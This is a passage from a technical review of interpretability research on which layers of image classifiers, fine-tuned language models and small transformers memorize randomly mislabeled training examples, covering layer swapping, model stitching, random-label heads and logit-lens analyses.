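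The test was easy because only two neighbouring layers could have learned the wrong labels, so missing them nearly 40% of the time is a serious failure. This is another reason to give Maini and colleagues' gradient comparison less weight than their retraining experiment. The result for probes is harder to apply to the image studies, because neighbour votes and manifold capacity detect the label itself rather than signs that an example is mislabeled. But it does show that the layer where a probe improves most can differ from the layer that learned the wrong labels. For instance, layer 7 might separate mislabeled examples only slightly, and layer 9 might make the difference easier to detect.

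Success in this test is weaker evidence that the methods work on ordinary models. Outside the chosen pair, a model and its counterpart had learned only from RTE, so their layers should have been nearly identical, and exchanging them should have changed almost no predictions. Swapping therefore had little chance of picking a wrong layer. In an ordinary model, every layer learns from the wrong labels, and several layers may each hold enough to produce them. Dankers and Titov also caution that freezing whole layers suits methods that change whole layers. The control shows that swapping and retraining can find wrong labels concentrated in a few layers, but not that they can measure each layer's contribution correctly when all twelve contribute.

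### From one layer to twelve

In ordinary fine-tuned models, changing a single layer had little effect. For most combinations of model and task, even changing the layer with the largest effect left the memorization error below 15%. This agrees with Maini and colleagues' retraining results in ResNet-9.

Changing larger blocks shows much more. Dankers and Titov give detailed error rates for OPT on RTE and SST-2, where fully undoing memorization took 7 to 10 layers. The errors below are for blocks at the two ends of the model, with the bottom nearest the input:

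| Layers changed | RTE, swapping | RTE, retraining | SST-2, swapping | SST-2, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Top 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bottom 6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Top 6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Bottom 9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top 9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The top three layers were unnecessary on both tasks, according to both methods. Because the researchers changed all three together, redundancy among the last layers cannot explain the result, whereas it could when Maini and colleagues reset one late layer at a time. On RTE, even retraining the top six layers removed almost none of the memorized wrong labels. The bottom layers mattered far more, although on SST-2 the layers around 6 to 8 were about as important as the first ones.

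Each swap tests whether the replaced layers are necessary for memorization and whether the remaining layers are sufficient. For example, replacing the top six layers of the model that memorized gives the same network as inserting its bottom six layers into the counterpart. On RTE, this network still produced about 70% of the wrong labels, while the reverse combination, with only the top six layers from the model that memorized, produced about 20%. The bottom six layers were therefore close to sufficient, at least when followed by layers that had learned the same task.

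The intermediate values may overstate memorization, because on a two-class task any ordinary error on a mislabeled example gives the wrong label it was assigned. The counterpart avoids these errors because it was trained on the true labels of these examples. But that training may not prevent them in a mixture of the two models, so some of the remaining wrong labels could be ordinary errors.

The counterpart's training may also explain why swapping removes more wrong labels than retraining. Swapped layers come from a model that learned the true labels of the mislabeled examples, so they may push those examples toward their true labels. Retrained layers learned nothing about these examples. For the bottom six layers, swapping reaches 0.8 and retraining 0.5 on RTE, while both reach 0.9 on SST-2. This difference between the tasks fits the explanation if the model generalizes better on SST-2,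 because retrained layers can then recognize the true class without having seen the example.

The errors also grow faster than the number of layers swapped. On RTE, swapping layer 1 alone gave an error of 0.2, and swapping any other single layer gave an error that rounded to 0.0. Even allowing for rounding, the errors for layers 1 to 6 add up to at most 0.5, but swapping all six together gave 0.8. This fits the additive model, in which the prediction flips only when enough of the wrong label's lead is gone.

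### The memorization centre of gravity

To compare tasks, Dankers and Titov summarize all the layers in one number. They average a layer's memorization error over the blocks that contain it and over all block sizes, which gives e_i for layer i. They then rescale these errors to weights α_i that sum to 1 and compute the centre of gravity:

centre = Σ α_i · i, with α_i = e_i / Σ e_j

If a four-layer model had errors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the centre would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.0. This is below the midpoint of 2.5, which equal errors would give, so the early layers matter more in this example. For twelve layers, the midpoint is 6.5.

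The published errors for OPT under swapping give a centre of about 5.9 for RTE and 6.1 for SST-2. Large blocks pull these values toward the midpoint, because the error of an eleven-layer block counts for all eleven layers. If layer 1 held every wrong label, so that any block containing it had an error of 1 and any other block had an error of 0, the centre would be about 4.3, not 1. If layer 12 held them all, it would be about 8.7. The RTE centre of 5.9 is therefore about a quarter of the way from the midpoint to 4.3, the lowest value we could expect.

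Across tasks and models, the centres were generally in the earlier layers, most clearly for the language-understanding tasks. This surprised the researchers because these tasks seem more complex than recognizing a topic, and people in the field usually assume that language models handle complex tasks in later layers.

Swapping and retraining ranked the twelve tasks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation with swapping was 0.79 for gradients and 0.55 for probes, and the probes placed memorization deeper. Rankings were also similar across the four models, with an average correlation of 0.85 between pairs of models under retraining. The order of the tasks is probably more reliable than the exact centre of any one of them.

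### A gradual drift between classes

Dankers and Titov then followed the mislabeled examples through the layers with what they call centroid analysis. One of their tasks, TREC, sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for. Suppose "Where is the Nile?" has the true label "location" and the assigned label "person". At each layer, the researchers average the activations of each of the two classes and draw a line through the two averages, the centroids. Every example's activations h then have a position on this line:

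p = (h − μ_true) · (μ_assigned − μ_true) / ‖μ_assigned − μ_true‖²

Here μ_true and μ_assigned are the centroids of the true and assigned classes, and p is 0 at μ_true and 1 at μ_assigned. (The paper measures the distance from the other end, which gives the same information.) The crossing is the first layer at which the mislabeled examples are, on average, closer to their assigned class than to their true class. If the average positions in four layers were 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the crossing would be at layer 3.

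In nearly all models and tasks, the mislabeled examples drifted gradually from one class to the other, starting in the first layers. This early drift is evidence about the weights, unlike a label that becomes readable only in late layers. The activations of layer 3 depend only on the input and on layers 1 to 3. The experimenters assigned the wrong labels at random, so nothing in the texts could make the mislabeled examples as a group lean toward their assigned classes. If they already lean that way at layer 3, the weights of the first three layers must contain some information about the wrong labels.

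The contrast with the abrupt change in VGG-16 may come partly from the measures. Centroid analysis averages over many examples along the one direction that separates the two classes, so it can detect small shifts that manifold capacity and neighbour votes miss. Running it on the early layers of VGG-16 would be informative, but the method has a weakness in early layers. Position along that direction means little where the two centroids nearly coincide, as they did for Pythia on a task about grammatical sentences.

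The drift also explains why changing lower layers is more effective. On every task, swapping the bottom six layers of OPT stopped the mislabeled examples from moving to their assigned class. Swapping the top six had a similar effect on only a few tasks, because on others, such as RTE and WiC, the examples had already moved to that class by layer 6.

Dankers (2025) reports in *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, a later analysis of the same experiments, that the higher layers also contribute to memorization. With the top six layers swapped, the examples stopped drifting after layer 6. Evidently, lower layers can steer higher ones toward a wrong label only if the higher layers have learned to respond. With the bottom six swapped, the higher layers still moved the examples a little toward the wrong class, so a corrected prediction does not prove that all traces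 of the wrong label are gone.

### Tasks the model generalizes on

The mislabeled examples crossed to their assigned class early in the language-understanding tasks and late in topic classification. In RTE and WiC, they leaned toward that class before the model had clearly separated the two classes. In the topic tasks, the model separated the classes early, and the mislabeled examples crossed only later.

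Dankers and Titov connect this to how well a model generalizes. They repeatedly trained models on a random half of the data and counted the held-out examples whose correct label got a probability above chance. The crossing was deeper on tasks where a model did better, with a rank correlation of 0.75 over all models, 0.88 for BERT, 0.94 for OPT and GPT-Neo, and 0.72 for Pythia. The centre of gravity correlated less strongly with generalization, at 0.56 over all models.

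A possible reason is that a model that generalizes well builds up evidence for the true class from the text, which later layers must override to output a wrong label. A model that generalizes poorly gets little such evidence from the text. It must then memorize many correct labels too, so its layers may treat mislabeled and correctly labeled examples similarly.

The correlation comes from only twelve tasks, which also differ in length of text, amount of data and number of classes. Most tasks with late crossings had more than two classes, so the researchers tested whether this explained the pattern. They reduced five of these tasks to their two most frequent classes and retrained the models. The crossing moved 0.85 layers earlier on average, but these tasks still differed starkly from the language-understanding ones, so the number of classes explains at most a small part of the pattern.

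Dankers and Titov conclude that, across tasks, the better a model performs, the closer it tends to come to generalizing in early layers and memorizing in late ones. Image networks also generalize well from correct labels, but good generalization alone does not make a network depend on its last layers, so it is not enough to explain the image results. ResNet-9 does well on MNIST, for example, yet Maini and colleagues could retrain any of its last few layers there without losing the wrong labels.

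### Deeper models and the effect of pretraining

The researchers repeated layer swapping on a larger version of OPT with 24 layers and 1.3 billion weights, training one model with wrong labels and one counterpart for each task. Memorization was again gradual, and the tasks fell in a similar order, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 with the smaller models. But small blocks now had the largest effect in the middle of the model, and the lowest layers mattered much less than before, so the finding that early layers matter most does not hold for models of every depth.

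Dankers suggests that this reflects how fine-tuning changes a pretrained model. She compared each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning and found that the early layers changed less in the larger model than in the 12-layer version of OPT. In Pythia, whose centres of gravity were unusually early, the earliest layers changed by far the most. Both cases fit the idea that a model memorizes wrong labels in the layers that fine-tuning changes most.

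If that account is right, the early centres partly reflect the models' pretraining and are a poor guide to networks trained from random weights, like the image networks. Small transformers trained from scratch, as in *Reason to Rote*, avoid this problem.

### Single examples

All these results describe mislabeled examples as a group. Memorization might look spread across layers only because different examples depend on different single layers. Dankers and Titov did not examine individual examples, but they consider this unlikely because changing one layer at a time removed so few wrong labels.

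The paper's results for OPT support its conclusion. If every wrong label depended on exactly one layer, each of the twelve single-layer swaps would remove a different set of labels, and the twelve errors would add up to about 1. For both RTE and SST-2, the sum is about 0.2, though it could be as high as 0.8 before rounding. At least a fifth of the wrong labels, and probably most of them, therefore survived every single-layer swap.

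The researchers also note that randomly changed labels are an artificial case. A sarcastic review with positive words and a negative correct label may require memorization too, but a model might handle it differently. Dankers adds that a layer may be the wrong unit to test, because it contains many more weights than those that hold the wrong labels.

### Larger language models

Later work on larger models trained with wrong labels has so far compared activations. Li and Sen (*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation after corrupting 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, accuracy on correctly labeled test reviews fell from 91% to 76% for GPT-2, from 94% to 58% for Qwen2 and from 94% to 85% for Llama-2.

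They then compared each model with one fine-tuned on correct data, checking at every layer whether both models treated the same test examples as similar. The early layers of the two models remained very similar, and differences generally grew in later layers, except for Qwen2 on translation. Li and Sen conclude that noise mainly affects layers that carry information about the task.

The experiment does not show where the models stored wrong labels, although its result looks like support for the late-layer view. The test examples had no memorized label, as in Stephenson and colleagues' rewinding experiment. Each layer also passes its changes to the next, so small changes in early weights can add up to a large difference near the output. The same models could show both this pattern and the early centres of gravity that Dankers and Titov found.

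Other recent studies of large language models examine text that a model repeats word for word from its pretraining data. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and found the lower layers most involved. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reports that lower layers contribute strongly when a model could guess the continuation, and the highest layers when it has to recall it. Unlike a wrong label, most words in a repeated passage follow from ordinary knowledge of the language, so these results do not settle where a fine-tuned classifier stores the wrong labels it has memorized. No one appears to have repeated the swapping and retraining tests with wrong labels on models of several billion weights.

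## Joining the layers of noisy and clean networks

Dankers and Titov could swap layers between language models because both models started from the same pretrained weights, so their layers still fitted together. The layers of image networks trained from different random weights don't fit together in this way. Channel 5 might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another, so the later layers of the first would process the activations of the second incorrectly. Model stitching addresses this by putting a small trainable layer between the two halves.

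Gupta, Saha and Rai stitched together layers from a clean network, trained on correct labels, and a noisy network, trained on partly wrong ones. Replacing the noisy network's early layers with clean ones drastically reduced memorization and improved generalization. The researchers still concluded that deeper layers play the dominant role in memorization.

### How stitching works

The experimenter cuts both networks after layer l, keeps the bottom half B of one and the top half T of the other, and puts a joining layer S between them. For an image x, the stitched network computes T(S(B(x))). Training updates only S.

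The joining layer is usually affine, meaning each output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), experimenters normally train this layer on the task itself. For convolutional networks, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses a 1×1 convolution, which recombines the channels at each position in the image without mixing positions. Experimenters can merge this convolution into a neighbouring layer, so the stitched network has the same architecture as the originals.

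In that paper, pairs of identically built networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, could be joined at any depth with almost no loss of accuracy. The result was similar when the two networks had trained on separate sets of images. So if joining a clean and a noisy network lowers accuracy a lot, their different starting weights are unlikely to be the reason.

### Clean layers below, noisy layers above

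Gupta and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several levels of label noise. In all of these settings, when they cleaned the noisy network's early layers up to a certain depth, it generalized about as well as a network trained only on correct labels. They conclude that early layers matter as much as deeper ones for generalization.

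This differs from what Stephenson and colleagues saw in VGG-16, where rewinding early layers never improved test accuracy. But they rewound one early layer at a time without any further training, so the old layer may have been incompatible with the layers around it. Stitching replaces all the layers below the cut and trains a joining layer to make the two parts compatible. The early layers of VGG-16 may therefore have contributed to memorization that single-layer rewinding could not reveal.

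Gupta and colleagues found that the reverse combination, with noisy early layers and clean deeper ones, could not memorize perfectly. They take this as evidence that the deeper layers play the dominant role. The result does show that the clean deeper layers lacked something, but a network with imperfect memorization could still have learned anywhere from almost none of the wrong labels to 95% of them. Replacing the noisy early layers with clean ones, meanwhile, reduced memorization drastically. Ranking the two halves would require comparing wrong-label accuracy in both combinations, with the networks split at the same layer.

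### How both halves can be needed

Suppose a network has memorized the label "dog" for 100 pictures of cats. Its early layers pass on two numbers, s and m. The number s is normally −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. In the noisy network, m is 3 for the 100 mislabeled cats and 0 for clean training images, while clean early layers always give 0. The later layers compute s + b·m and answer "dog" if the result is positive, with b = 1 in the noisy network and b = 0 in the clean one. For 20 of the 100 cats, the noisy early layers have also changed s to +1. Leaving out the joining layer for now, the four combinations give:

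| Early layers | Later layers | Wrong labels produced |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Noisy | 100 |
| Clean | Noisy | 0 |
| Noisy | Clean | 20 |
| Clean | Clean | 0 |

This example reproduces both of Gupta and colleagues' findings, though nothing in it makes the later layers dominant. Clean early layers remove the memorization, and noisy early layers joined to clean later ones can't memorize perfectly. For 80 of the cats, the later layers associate the detail m with the answer "dog", but only the noisy early layers supply that detail. For the other 20, the noisy early layers are enough.

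The example also shows why generalization could improve. If m happens to be 2 for a new picture of a cat, the noisy network computes −1 + 2 = 1 and outputs "dog". With clean early layers, m is 0 and the output is "cat". The later layers still have b = 1, so their weights still contain the association, but nothing triggers it.

When the network needs both of two parts to produce the wrong label, an experimenter who replaces either one will see the label disappear and may conclude that it was stored in that part. Redundant storage is the opposite case, in which either part is enough to produce the wrong label.

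### What the joining layer can add or hide

A joining layer could change the third row of the table. If it replaced s with s + m, the clean later layers would receive +2 for 80 of the mislabeled cats and +4 for the other 20, and would answer "dog" for all of them. The joining layer would then hold the association that the clean later layers lacked. Whether it learns to do this depends on its training labels:

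| Joining layer trained on | If the wrong labels appear | If they don't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | The joining layer may have memorized them | The halves lack something that the joining layer could not supply |
| Correct labels for all examples | The frozen halves produce them despite training against them | The joining layer may have learned to suppress them |
| Clean examples only | The frozen halves hold enough to produce them | Inconclusive, as in layer retraining |

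Gupta and colleagues' two main findings both concern wrong labels that the joined network does not predict. The findings are strongest if the joining layer was trained on the noisy labels, because that training could have restored the memorization but did not do so fully. If the layer was trained on correct labels, its training could explain some of the drop in memorization and some of the gain in generalization.

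The size of the joining layer also matters, because a larger one could store more of the wrong labels itself. In a standard ResNet-18, a 1×1 convolution has 4,160 parameters near the input (64 × 64 weights and 64 constants) and 262,656 near the output, where there are 512 channels. If 10% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, the 5,000 wrong labels amount to about 16,000 bits. A linear classifier can fit about two random binary labels per weight. By that rough standard, a joining layer near the input could hold about half of those bits, and one near the output could hold more than thirty times the full amount. Wrong labels that the joined network predicts are therefore weaker evidence about the frozen halves when the cut is late.

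The early layers of real clean networks probably don't discard the detail m completely either. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that, between small residual networks, a layer's activations could replace those of any proportionally earlier layer in the other network. One possible explanation in the paper is that networks keep most of an image's fine detail throughout. If so, a clean network would still pass on whatever distinguishes a mislabeled cat, but more faintly than a noisy network that has learned to amplify it.

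One control would be to join two clean networks and train the joining layer on the noisy labels. Neither half has memorized any wrong labels, so any wrong-label accuracy above the baseline must come from the joining layer. Subtracting this excess accuracy at each depth would give a fairer estimate of what the noisy halves contribute.

High accuracy after stitching is also poor evidence that two networks represent images in the same way. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* reports that training the joining layer on the task can make very distant layers look similar, even when they are known to work differently. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. They even did so with clustered random noise. This can work because, if the bottom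 half produces one cluster of activations per class, the joining layer only has to move each cluster to the region that the top half classifies as that class.

Gupta and colleagues also report that cleaning the early layers makes the noisy network's deeper layers function more like those of the clean network. The deeper layers can evidently work well with clean input, but they may still contain every association with a wrong label, as the later layers with b = 1 do in the example.

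### Heads that predict random labels

A joining layer that can memorize labels is a problem for stitching. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) used the same ability as a measurement. They gave every training image a second label, drawn at random and fixed throughout training. They trained a head, made of one linear layer and a softmax, to predict this label from the network's activations. The network itself learned only from the ordinary classes.

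The idea comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Suppose a coin flip gives each of m images a label σ_i of +1 or −1, and a function h answers +1 or −1 for each image. The complexity is

R = E_σ [ max over h of (1/m) Σ σ_i · h(x_i) ]

where E_σ is the average over all possible coin flips. (The formal definition uses a supremum instead of a maximum, in case no single function is best.) The average inside the brackets is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a function with accuracy a scores 2a − 1. If the best function in the class typically fits 75% of the random labels, R is 0.5. If some function in the class fits every possible set of labels, R is 1.

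Suppose there are two images and only two functions, "always +1" and "always −1". One function scores 1 when the coins agree, and both score 0 when the coins differ. The coins agree half the time, so R is 0.5. Adding the two functions that answer differently for the two images raises R to 1.

Complexity matters because it limits how far test error can exceed training error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

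test error ≤ training error + R + 3·√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. A class with R = 0.1 and no training errors would have a test error of at most about 12%. For a class that can fit any labels, R is 1, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

Accuracy on random labels only estimates this quantity. Training may not find the best function, and researchers use a few random labelings instead of all of them. Becker and colleagues also used thousands of possible labels where the definition has two. As a check, they trained wide residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 and found a correlation of 0.93 between the head's accuracy and that of a whole network trained on random labels. Anything that grows with width would correlate to some extent, so this is better evidence that the head measures a network's overall capacity than that it measures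 what one layer does.

### Accuracy by depth

The main experiment trained a vision transformer with twelve blocks on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. There were 100,000 random labels, so about 13 images shared each label and guessing would be right 0.001% of the time. A head at the end of the network reached about 70% accuracy. With a separate head after every block, accuracy was almost zero after the first block, rose with depth, and was high in the later blocks.

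Becker and colleagues checked whether accuracy was low early in training only because the head had not yet learned enough. They froze the network at each epoch's checkpoint and trained a new head on it. The new head could not fit the random labels on the untrained network, and its accuracy was still low at early checkpoints. The rise in accuracy therefore depends on what the network learns.

The curve was different for RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer language model that Becker and colleagues trained to sort questions by topic. Accuracy peaked at layer 7 and then fell, probably because the later layers make texts on the same topic more alike, so a head has less information to tell them apart.

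The head memorized the random labels, since the networks never trained on them. The curves therefore don't show where the two networks memorize, even though they resemble such a map, late for images and in the middle for text. In the standard design of this vision transformer, the last block gives the head 768 numbers per image, so the head has about 77 million weights. The random labels amount to about 21 million bits, so the head has more than enough capacity to store the associations, and the network only has to supply activations that differ enough from image to image. In the example with the cats, the network supplies m and the head learns b.

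High accuracy at layer 12 therefore shows that a linear layer placed there could memorize labels for most of the training images, but not that the network's own later layers do so in ordinary training. Most ImageNet photographs look like their class, so a network can label them correctly without using the details that distinguish one photograph from another.

Becker and colleagues calculated how often the head was right about each CIFAR-100 image over 50 training runs and compared this with an established memorization score. That score measures how much more often networks give an image its label when they have trained on it. The correlation was only 0.08, although the head's accuracy on each image was highly repeatable. Becker and colleagues argue that the established score really measures generalization. For mislabeled examples, though, the score is close to the definition of memorization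 used here, since a network reliably gives an image a random wrong label only if it trained on the image with that label.

Becker and colleagues did not report how well a head can fit random labels for images that the network never trained on. If it fit them as well as it fit random labels for an equal number of training images, the measure would reflect how well the activations distinguish photographs in general, rather than any memory of the training set.

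### Suppressing what the head can read

Training the network against the heads gives better evidence that they detect something relevant to wrong labels. Becker and colleagues added a penalty of −log(1 − p) to the network's loss, where p is the probability that the head gives to an image's random label. (The paper omits the minus sign, which would reward the network for making the random labels easier to predict.) The head is still trained to predict the random labels, while the network learns to make this harder.

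With 10% of ImageNet's training labels changed, a stronger penalty lowered the network's accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on the intact ones stayed high. Test accuracy peaked at a setting where this difference was especially clear. So the details that let a head tell images apart are among those the network uses to memorize wrong labels. But like Singhal and Kim's changes to layer normalization, the penalty acts throughout training, so it does not show where an ordinarily trained network stores wrong labels.

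The penalty also changed which layers contained readable image-specific details. In networks trained on correct labels, penalizing only the head after block 12 reduced random-label accuracy there and in the blocks just below, but raised it in blocks 2 to 6. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network began turning these details into class information earlier, where the penalized head could not read them. Extra heads that predicted the ordinary classes became more accurate in the earlier layers, which they take as support for this explanation.

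When they penalized only the head after block 8, random-label accuracy fell almost to zero at that block but recovered quickly in the blocks above. Those blocks receive information about the image only through block 8, so its output must still have contained the details, in a form or a place that the head could not use. Similarly, accuracy is near zero after the first block of an ordinary network because a linear head can't yet use the details, although they are present.

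## Small transformers trained on wrong sums and relations

The effects of wrong labels are easier to trace in sums and short chains of facts than in image recognition, because the steps to the correct answer can be written down in advance. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained small transformers on sums and on chains of facts, with a few wrong answers mixed in, and followed those answers through layers, attention heads and neurons. The wrong answers appeared in the later layers, and the models still depended on parts of the correct computation to produce them.

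### Two tasks with known rules

The models were GPT-2-style transformers trained from random weights, so pretraining can't have influenced where they memorized mislabeled examples, though it may have in the fine-tuned language classifiers.

In the first task, the model adds two numbers between 1000 and 4999. The researchers trained it on 40,000 sums and tested it on 10,000 others. They replaced some answers with random numbers that differ from the true sum in every digit. For example, 3536 + 4028 was given as 6108 instead of 7564.

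The second task uses invented people. From separate sentences, the model learns that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It then has to answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work this out, it has to identify Drew, whom the question doesn't mention. The researchers call Drew the bridge entity. A wrong training answer replaces Helen with a random name.

Du and colleagues corrupted 2, 5 or 10% of the sums and 5 or 10% of the questions about people. Results were similar across these rates, and the researchers mostly report those for 5%, which means 2,000 wrong sums or 320 wrong names. The addition model had four layers and the relation model eight. At first, both models gave the correct answers to the corrupted examples. By the end of training, they gave the wrong answers from the training data for nearly all of them and still answered new examples almost perfectly.

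The analysis focuses on the answer's first token, which in the example is 6 instead of the correct 7. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the addition model almost always completed the correct sum, although it had never trained on it. Memorizing 6108 therefore affects the model's output mainly at the first digit.

### The logit lens

A transformer keeps a running list of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. After the last layer, the model normalizes the list and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U, which gives a score for each possible next token. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, applies these two steps to the list x_l after an earlier layer l:

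scores_l = LN(x_l) · W_U

Here LN is the final normalization. The top score shows what the model would answer if the remaining layers added nothing.

The lens has no weights of its own to train, so it can't memorize anything. A probe trained on addition could memorize one likely first digit for each pair of leading digits and be right about half the time without using the model's computation. However, the lens misses information in a form that only later layers can use.

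The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 3 is the addition model's last. For the wrong sums, the lens gave these approximate results:

| First digit read by the lens | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct digit | 50% | 0% |
| Assigned wrong digit | 10% | 100% |

True sums in this task begin with one of eight digits, 2 to 9, so at 50% accuracy the baseline for ordinary error is (1 − 0.5)/7, or about 7%. The 10% after layer 2 is only slightly above that. Du and colleagues saw the same order when they trained a much larger model, with the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 architecture, on the sums, also from random weights.

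For the relation task, linear probes were trained on 80% of the questions with wrong answers and tested on the rest. After layer 5, the probes still recovered the correct name more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. They could recover the wrong name from layer 4 onwards, around the middle of the eight layers. With 320 wrong answers, only 64 questions remain for testing, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little.

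### Removing the bridge

To test whether the model uses the correct answer it computes or ignores it, the researchers removed the bridge entity from the relation model's activations. They trained a linear probe to identify Drew and the other bridge entities, projected the activations onto the directions that the probe doesn't use, and repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time, which took at most three rounds. They then let the model continue from the altered activations.

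Removing the bridge, such as Drew, made the memorized names considerably less probable, especially at layer 2, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to match each question to a name. Removing it hurt the correct answers on new questions even more.

The controls for this experiment look too weak. A probe for 20 people can use up to 20 directions, so three rounds may remove as many as 60 of the 256 dimensions. Each of the two controls removed only one direction, that of either a random vector or the average bridge vector. Some of the damage could therefore come from how many directions the researchers removed rather than what those directions represented. Removing the same number of random directions would settle this.

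They also estimated which connections between heads and layers the models need for each kind of answer. Their measure, faithfulness, is the share of an answer's score that survives a change:

faithfulness = (s_patched − s_corrupt) / (s_clean − s_corrupt)

The score s_clean comes from a normal run, s_corrupt from a run with another example's information, and s_patched from a normal run with one part swapped. If the digit 6 scores 10 in the normal run, 2 in the corrupt run and 4 after the swap, faithfulness is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25.

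Most of the connections needed for correct answers to new examples were also needed for memorized answers. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that memorization builds on the general computation. But in the addition model, the memorized answers needed a very large share of all connections, so we would expect a large overlap even if memorization didn't build on the general computation. The bridge experiment is better evidence because it interferes with one identified step.

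### No single key

The model might recognize that 3536 + 4028 is one of the exceptions by using the whole input as a key to look up the digit 6. Losing any part of the input would then lose the answer. Alternatively, each part of the input might add some evidence for 6, so that losing one part would only weaken the evidence.

The researchers tested this on attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that carry information from one token to another. They disabled a head by letting each token attend only to itself. In the relation model, the important heads correspond to steps in the reasoning. One in layer 0 attends to the first person (Adam), two in layer 1 attend to the first relation (mentor), and one in layer 2 attends to the second relation (crush). Disabling the head in layer 0, the head in layer 2, or both of the redundant heads in layer 1 greatly reduced faithfulness on new questions.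 Memorized answers suffered less, but a strict lookup would not be expected to depend on these heads at all.

In the addition model, two heads in layer 0 attend to the thousands digits and two to the hundreds digits. Removing the thousands heads made ordinary addition much worse and harmed memorized answers less. Removing the hundreds heads harmed memorized answers about as much as removing the thousands heads did, but barely affected ordinary addition. In the example, the correct first digit is 3 + 4 = 7, and the hundreds digits matter only if they produce a carry. The memorized 6 depends on both pairs of digits.

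It must also depend on the remaining digits. There are 1,600 combinations of thousands and hundreds digits for the two numbers, so about 25 of the 40,000 training sums share each combination. The model needs the tens or units digits to distinguish 3536 + 4028 from the other sums that begin with 35 and 40.

Du and colleagues call this a distributed encoding, meaning that multiple inputs and intermediate results contribute to a wrong answer. The term does not imply that the answer is stored across multiple layers, since a single layer could combine evidence from all eight digits.

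### Outlier heuristics

To see what memorization changes in individual neurons, the researchers compared the neurons in each layer's fully connected part between the finished addition model and its checkpoint from step 1,000, which still gave the correct answers. For a given wrong sum, they replaced one neuron's activation in the finished model with its activation in the checkpoint and recorded how far the faithfulness of the memorized answer fell.

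At the checkpoint, the most influential neuron for 3536 + 4028 responds strongly to results between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The true sum, 7564, is in the second range, and the neuron's activation is 2.07. In the finished model, the neuron still responds to roughly the same ranges, but its activation for this sum has dropped to 0.18. The drop helps the model predict 6 instead of 7.

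Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic, building on the finding by Nikankin and colleagues (2025) that language models do arithmetic with many neurons that each follow a simple rule of thumb, such as "the result is in this range". The model memorizes a wrong sum by making it an exception to rules it already has. The activation patterns had clear boundaries at the checkpoint and look noisier afterwards. For each of four more wrong sums, the most influential neuron changed in a similar way.

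The researchers then swapped the activations of all the neurons in one layer at a time. In the higher layers, activations from the checkpoint sharply reduced the faithfulness of memorized answers but only slightly affected new sums, on which accuracy returned to 100%. In the lower layers, even activations from a random other sum did little harm to either kind of answer. The neurons there contribute little to the first digit, although the attention heads in layer 0 are essential.

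This separation is cleaner than any from experiments on image classifiers, but it was found by restoring activations rather than weights. The fall from 2.07 to 0.18 may be due to the neuron's own weights or to the layers below, and restoring the checkpoint's activation reverses both effects. It also adds positive evidence for 7, as swapping layers may have done for the true class in the language classifiers. Rewinding one layer's weights and recomputing the activations would show how much of the change comes from that layer.

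A model with four layers and 256 activations per token memorized all the wrong sums, while one with eight layers and 128 activations did not. Du and colleagues conclude that wider models memorize better. In the standard design, however, the number of weights in each layer grows with the square of the width, so the wider model also had about twice as many weights in total. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the width or the number of weights made the difference.

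### Rule and exceptions in the same neurons

Modular addition allows an even closer look, because researchers know what weights would solve it. With modulus 113, 60 + 70 gives 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, with up to 80% of the answers wrong. At 80%, only about 1,280 training answers are correct.

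Each hidden neuron has one weight for every value of the first number, one for every value of the second, and one for every possible answer. When all labels are correct, these three lists become waves of the same frequency ω:

- u_i = λ cos(2πωi/113 + φ_a)
- v_j = λ cos(2πωj/113 + φ_b)
- w_k = λ cos(2πωk/113 + φ_a + φ_b)

Together, such neurons give each possible answer c a score proportional to the sum of cos(2πω(a + b − c)/113) over the frequencies ω. If all 56 frequencies contribute equally, the sum is 56 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer. This solution is exact for neurons that square their input. Liu and Lu found that networks with the more common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, approximate it.

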